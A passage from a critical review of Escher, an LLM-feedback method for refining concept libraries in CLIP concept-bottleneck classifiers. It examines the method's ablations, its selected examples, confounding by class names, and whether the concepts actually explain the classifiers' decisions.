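Another CbD experiment tests whether Escher can repair a poor library. Sehgal and colleagues randomly deleted half or three quarters of each class's initial concepts, then ran Escher on the rest. With only a quarter of the concepts left, CbD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 76.20% to 67.50%. Escher raises it to 78.00%, slightly above the 77.80% it reaches from the full library. The increase from 67.50% amounts to 105 more correct answers on the estimated 1,000 test images, far too many to be due to chance. This is the best evidence that Escher can add useful concepts without labels, though most of the improvement only makes up for what the deletion removed.

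On Flowers, Escher reaches 83.33% when it starts from a quarter of the initial concepts and 81.37% when it starts from all of them, which would again be a difference of two images. The team suggests that a smaller initial library sometimes lets Escher find better concepts. That may be true, but on the bird collections, deleting concepts sometimes helps CbD even without Escher. On NABirds, removing half the concepts raises CbD's accuracy from 53.61% to 54.38%, a gain of 0.77 points, compared with Escher's gain of 0.69 points from the full library. Deleting poor concepts can therefore help CbD as much as adding good ones, but Escher adds concepts without deleting any.

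Sehgal and colleagues report a single score for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. Escher draws its pairs at random and the LLM's answers can vary, so two runs with the same settings can give different results. LM4CV with Escher scores 94.90% on Food101 in the main results but 94.97% in the ablations, which may come from this variation or from a misprint. The 0.07-point difference is trivial, but it is more than half of the 0.13-point gain that the main table reports for that dataset.

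## Whether the concepts explain the classifier's decisions

When Escher identifies a male ring-necked pheasant, it can list the concepts that scored highest, such as "metallic green head and neck". This list explains the decision only if people can read the concepts, the concepts are true of the class, and the classifier relies on the features they name. The green head concept is readable and true of the bird, but it would not explain the decision if CLIP's score for it came from the bird's outline or the field behind it.

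Escher's concepts are short English phrases that anyone can read one at a time, but a whole library is harder to read. Yan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to check thousands of concepts by hand, and with a learned adapter every concept can affect the score of every class.

### The team's claims and the limits it concedes

The project page of *Escher* says that the loop usually produces a library "much more interpretable and useful than the initial concept library". Sehgal and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they count interpretability as an advantage of concept-bottleneck models only "if the concepts are interpretable". They do not measure interpretability, and they report no user study, no expert check of the concepts and no test of what happens when a concept is removed.

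According to the project page, Escher cannot guarantee that its concepts are correct, because they come from an LLM, and the concepts that seem most important may reflect biases from the VLM's training and could mislead researchers. These are serious limitations for a method that the same page introduces with a story about scientists learning to see subtle traits. The page also describes pseudo-confusion as too imprecise for general use, says that feedback for broader visual reasoning remains a challenge, and suggests trying VLMs more advanced than CLIP.

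### Four corrected photographs

The paper's evidence for interpretability consists of selected examples. Four are photographs that CbD misclassified at first and classified correctly after Escher added concepts.

The first example is a male pheasant that CbD initially classified as female, with almost equal average scores for the two classes. After five rounds, the library contained "metallic green head and neck" and CbD classified the bird correctly. The concept accurately describes the male, and a birdwatcher would use the same feature because the female is brown.

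The example does not show that CLIP used the feature, because the answer would also have changed if the phrase had raised the male's score for some other reason. The same figure includes the concept "teetering walking motion", which a still photograph cannot show, so any score for it must come from something else in the image. Deleting the concept about the green head would have shown whether the phrase changed the answer, and recolouring the head in the photograph would have shown whether the phrase's score depended on the feature.

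In the second example, CbD mistook *Cautleya spicata*, a flower of the ginger family, for red ginger. The concepts are at least visible features, mostly colours, such as "bright yellow to orange flowers" and "stems with a reddish tint at the base".

The third is an adult herring gull that CbD misclassified as an immature one. One of the concepts shown is "yellow legs and feet". North American herring gulls have pink legs at every age, so the concept is wrong for either class, and an expert check would have caught it.

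The last example is the Hyundai hatchback, which CbD mistook for a Honda wagon. Some of the Hyundai's initial concepts barely describe it. "Specific color or paint job" doesn't specify a colour, and "year (2012)" is not a visible feature. CLIP scored a phrase about the seats, dashboard and steering wheel at 0.2261, almost the same as "hatchback body style" at 0.2267. Escher never deletes concepts, so these phrases still counted towards the Hyundai's average when the classifier classified the photograph correctly.

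All four examples are successes. The paper shows no photograph that Escher newly misclassified and no random sample of its concepts, so readers cannot tell how common good and bad concepts are.

### How much the class name contributes

A concept's score may partly reflect the class name, because the original CbD puts that name in every prompt and CLIP can classify many images from the name alone.

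Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested how much the descriptions add. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class name but replaces the description with random words or characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets for three versions of CLIP:

| Version of CLIP | Name with LLM description | Name with random text |
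|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 58.56 | 58.57 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.14 | 68.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.77 | 54.20 |

With ViT-B/32, accuracy was 57.34% using the class name alone, so random text produced all of the small gain. Roth and colleagues attribute most of that gain to averaging, since several variations on a prompt give a steadier estimate of a class than a single prompt. They also tried scoring each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. If CLIP were recognising individual features, this should have worked at least as well, but accuracy fell.

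Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, did the reverse by removing the class names and keeping the original CbD descriptions. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the descriptions carry some visual information, but far less than the names.

One reason is that an LLM describes the typical member of a class, whatever the images look like. For example, it describes strawberries as red, but the sketches in one version of ImageNet show them without colour. When Gare and colleagues used training images to choose five descriptions per class from the same pool, accuracy rose to 19.4%. Escher's feedback also comes from the images, so it might help, but it doesn't identify which description failed.

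#### Whether Escher's prompts contain the name

Escher's CbD prompts very probably include the class name, although Sehgal and colleagues do not specify this and their formula scores each concept on its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed class names from all the descriptions they analysed, including Escher's, before measuring the descriptions' quality. Two of that paper's four authors, Sehgal and Sun, had also worked on Escher. On their poster, Lin and colleagues print CbD's descriptions with a slot for the class name and call Escher's "iteratively refined CBD descriptors".

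The accuracy figures also suggest that CbD's decisions depend mostly on the species names. In the Escher experiments on CUB, CbD was only about three points less accurate than CLIP with names alone. Descriptions without names would probably do much worse, as they did on ImageNet. Deleting three quarters of each species' initial concepts raised CbD's accuracy by half a point, which is easy to understand if the decisions depend little on the concepts.

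If each phrase CLIP scored included the Hyundai's name, a photograph of the car could match the phrase containing "year (2012)" well without showing anything about the year. The printed concepts and scores would then look like separate pieces of evidence, although the name contributed to every score.

The class name would not account for Escher's gains under CbD, because it would be in the prompts both before and after Escher updates the library. A longer list of prompts is also unlikely to explain all of the gains. In one experiment, Roth and colleagues gave all classes in a dataset the same random selection of LLM descriptions, and doubling the number of descriptions raised average accuracy by only 0.13 points. Most of Escher's gains under CbD were larger, though some may amount to only a few more correctly classified images.

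### A test of Escher's own concepts

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of descriptions. On their poster, Lin and colleagues show a great crested flycatcher with random descriptions, including "a blackbird with red and yellow wing markings". The classifier identified the bird correctly with these descriptions, but misidentified it as an Acadian flycatcher with CbD's more sensible ones.

Lin and colleagues therefore measured whether descriptions preserve visual similarity once the class names are gone. They pooled the descriptions of all classes and represented each image by its CLIP scores on the whole pool. For each image, they found the k most similar images according to these scores. They then found the k most similar according to DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without text. The alignment score is the average overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

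alignment = (number of shared neighbours) / k

On CUB, NABirds and CIFAR-100, Escher's concepts had alignment scores at least as high as CbD's, and both scored higher than random descriptions. Class names used as descriptions scored highest. When the class names were present, the random descriptions classified images about as accurately as the others, despite their low alignment.

This is the best evidence that Escher's concepts contain visual information of their own. It is weaker evidence that they improve on CbD's, because Escher's library is larger, and a larger set of phrases can preserve more of the differences between images regardless of what the phrases mean. Lin and colleagues do not describe a comparison with sets of equal size. Measuring alignment also cannot show whether a concept is true. For example, a phrase about yellow legs could help group gulls together even if none of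 them had yellow legs.

Their second measure tests whether Escher's concepts become better suited to CLIP over the rounds. For each concept, they found the closest captions in a large public collection of images and captions used to train CLIP models, then averaged how well those captions matched their images. On CIFAR-100 and CUB, this average rose steadily as Escher ran, along with accuracy, but the trend was weaker on NABirds.

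The rise fits Escher's central hypothesis that feedback can bring the LLM's phrases closer to what the VLM handles well. But Lin and colleagues also found that rarer phrases tend to score higher on this measure, probably because they are more specific. An LLM repeatedly asked for new distinguishing features will tend to write more specific phrases anyway, so the scores might rise without useful feedback. Applying the same measure to the version of Escher with random pairs and no history would help separate the two explanations.

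### A learned adapter can ignore what the words mean

The class name is less of a concern with a learned adapter, but there is another way for a classifier to bypass the meaning of its concepts. Suppose that CLIP's image embedding v contains d numbers and the library contains m concepts. Let T be the table whose rows are the text embeddings of the concepts, all scaled to length 1 like v. The concept scores are then Tv. The adapter W turns them into class scores:

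W(Tv) = (WT)v

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier applied directly to the image embedding. Now take any linear classifier A, such as one trained on image embeddings without any concepts. If T has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent, one can set

W = A(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ

which gives WT = A. The concept-bottleneck model then gives exactly the same answers as A on every image. The argument uses only the independence of the text embeddings, so the phrases could be about anything. With ViT-L/14, d is 768, and 768 suitable phrases are enough.

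A large library also makes the adapter's weights hard to interpret. When there are more concepts than dimensions, many different adapters give identical class scores, because adding any table N for which NT = 0 to W leaves the scores unchanged. With 3,810 concepts and 768 dimensions, each class has at least 3,042 independent ways to change its weights without changing its score on any image. One adapter might place a large weight on the green head and another none, even though both classify every photograph the same way. Training produces one of these adapters, but accuracy alone gives no reason to treat its weights as the explanation.

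In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the same general objection to concept-bottleneck models with a linear adapter, warning that predictions may be accurate even when the concept scores do not represent the concepts they are labelled with. Yan and colleagues had already observed this on CUB. They used ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions, and replaced GPT-3's concepts with random groups of one to five English words. Accuracy was as good as with GPT-3's concepts when they used 512 groups, not much lower with 256, and sharply lower with 64. The meaning of the words therefore matters much more when there are few groups.

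#### How many concepts Escher's adapter used

The strength of this argument depends on how many concepts the adapter kept in the main runs, which the Escher paper does not report. LM4CV normally keeps only a small subset of its concepts. If Escher's runs did the same, the adapter could not reproduce every linear classifier. But Sehgal and colleagues mention fitting adapters with up to 5,000 concepts, and their control with extra concepts had 3,810. These figures suggest that at least some adapters used far more than 768 concepts, but they don't show whether the main runs did.

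That control can also be used against the argument. If the words did not matter, 3,810 ordinary concepts should have worked as well as Escher's, and on CUB they did far worse. But if both libraries had full rank and the adapters used all the concepts, both could express exactly the same classifiers, so the difference would have to come from training. Escher's concepts may have made good weights easier to find, or its adapter may have trained for longer. If LM4CV instead selected a small subset of the concepts, better concepts could explain the difference directly.

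The control does not show in either case that the classifier relies on the named features. A more informative control would replace Escher's concepts with the same number of random phrases and give the adapter the same training over the same rounds. Roth and colleagues had proposed random text as a sanity check for methods that use LLM descriptions, but the Escher paper does not report this check.

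### Testing truth and reliance separately

*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with a feedback loop similar to Escher's. An LLM writes concepts, the system scores them on images, and the LLM writes more for classes that the current concepts cannot identify. Unlike Escher, the system deletes concepts that contribute to no class or duplicate another concept. It also uses an LLM to check whether each concept fits each class, and a concept that fails the check for a class cannot count in favour of that class.

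To measure interpretability, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo ten multiple-choice questions about each class. Five asked whether the concepts that contributed most to the class were true of it. The other five asked the LLM to pick the class from a list of five, given only the concepts. The interpretability score is the average of the two parts. Removing the fact check had very different effects on accuracy and interpretability:

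| Dataset | Accuracy with check | Accuracy without | Interpretability with check | Interpretability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.63 | 76.95 | 79.30 | 39.60 |
| Flowers | 89.51 | 89.61 | 82.35 | 35.59 |
| Pets | 89.62 | 89.94 | 68.92 | 39.46 |

Accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets while interpretability fell by roughly half. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts that produced it are true, and Escher does not fact-check them.

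However, the feedback loop in Jiang and colleagues' system raised the interpretability score by an average of about 11 points over the initial concepts on three datasets. This supports Escher's general idea that feedback from images can produce better concepts, although part of the gain may come from the loop's ability to delete concepts. Jiang and colleagues compared their system with LaBo and LM4CV, but not with Escher.

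A high score on this measure may partly reflect agreement between two related models, because GPT-4o checked the facts and GPT-4-turbo graded the result. The questions also contain no images, so they can test whether pheasants have green heads, but not whether CLIP responded to the green head in a particular photograph.

Shi and colleagues design their classifier to rely on the concepts. They use an object detector, a model that locates named things in images, to mark which concepts are visible in each training image, and they train the concept scores to match. This ties a concept's score to the presence of the feature, as far as the detector can be trusted. They also replace the linear adapter with a method that computes a class's score only from the few concepts that contribute most to the match between the image and the class name.

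In a test that limits each decision to about five concepts, their model averaged 71.08% on four datasets, 2.48 points above the best earlier method they tested. This limit makes it much harder for a classifier to rebuild the image embedding from thousands of scores, and it lets a person read everything that went into a decision. Escher's learned adapters could be tested under the same limit, with and without the concepts added by the loop. If most of the gain remained, the added concepts would be a more credible explanation for it.
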